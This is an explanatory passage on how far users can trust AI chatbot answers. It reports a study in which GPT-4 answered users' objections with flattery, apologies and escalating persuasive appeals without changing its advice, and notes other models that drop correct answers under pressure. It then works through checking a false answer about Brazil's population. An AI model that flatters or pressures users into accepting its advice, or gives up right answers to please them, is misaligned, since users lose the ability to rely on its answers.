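Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified how the model responded when people questioned its advice.

When the consultants first objected, GPT-4 added more statistics to support its conclusion. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to try harder, but did not change its recommendation. If they still objected, it used a wider range of appeals to logic, credibility and emotion.

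The study gives good reason not to treat a chatbot's defense of its answer as a check on whether the answer is right. It is weaker evidence about how often people give in, because Walsh reports no comparison with consultants who checked the advice another way. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A model can also be right to keep defending its advice, especially when people object without giving a reason.

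Models can also change their answers too easily. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models did so when users challenged them. In the student chat logs, one person told ChatGPT that the answer was A and that it should say so. If a model agrees after an instruction like that, its agreement is not evidence that the answer is right. Since a model may keep a wrong answer or abandon a right one under pressure, users can learn little about whether an answer is right by challenging it.

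It is better to give the AI new evidence, such as a passage that conflicts with its answer, or to check outside the conversation, as the researchers recommend. They also suggest that organizations use a second AI to criticize the first. That may catch some errors, but participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, who believed a second AI had checked the answers, missed about 60% of the false ones.

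### Checking one answer

The false answer about Brazil shows how a reader can check an answer without opening a link. The first step is to isolate the claim. The explanation mentions land area and several other facts, but the question depends only on whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. Two-thirds of 430 million is about 287 million, far more than the 213 million given for Brazil, so if the answer's own figures are roughly right, its conclusion is wrong.

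The next step is to open a cited page that could settle the question. One set of links in the experiment led to the CIA's World Factbook, Macrotrends and Worldometer. The first two pages covered only Brazil, so they could confirm only half of the comparison, while the Worldometer page covered the whole continent. A reader who opened just the first link might find the right population for Brazil and wrongly think they had verified the whole answer.

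Then the reader needs an independent source. Population websites often take their figures from the United Nations, so two sites that agree may be repeating the same estimate. Brazil's own census counted about 203 million people in 2022. The answer gave 213 million, but that difference doesn't matter here because both figures are far from 287 million. When a small difference does matter, such as whether a museum opened in 1986 or 1987, the reader needs a source close to the event, like the museum itself.

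How much to check an answer depends on what is at stake. For a pub quiz, the arithmetic is enough, but someone writing a textbook should also look up the census. Most false answers do not contain an obvious contradiction like this one, so the harder decision is whether to check an answer that looks fine. The five-minute check in the earlier example is worth doing when the chance of error is above 10.4% if a missed error wastes an hour, or above 2.1% if it wastes five. An answer with no visible contradiction, from a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, had a 7.7% chance of being wrong. It is therefore reasonable to accept that answer without checking when an hour is at stake, but not when five are.
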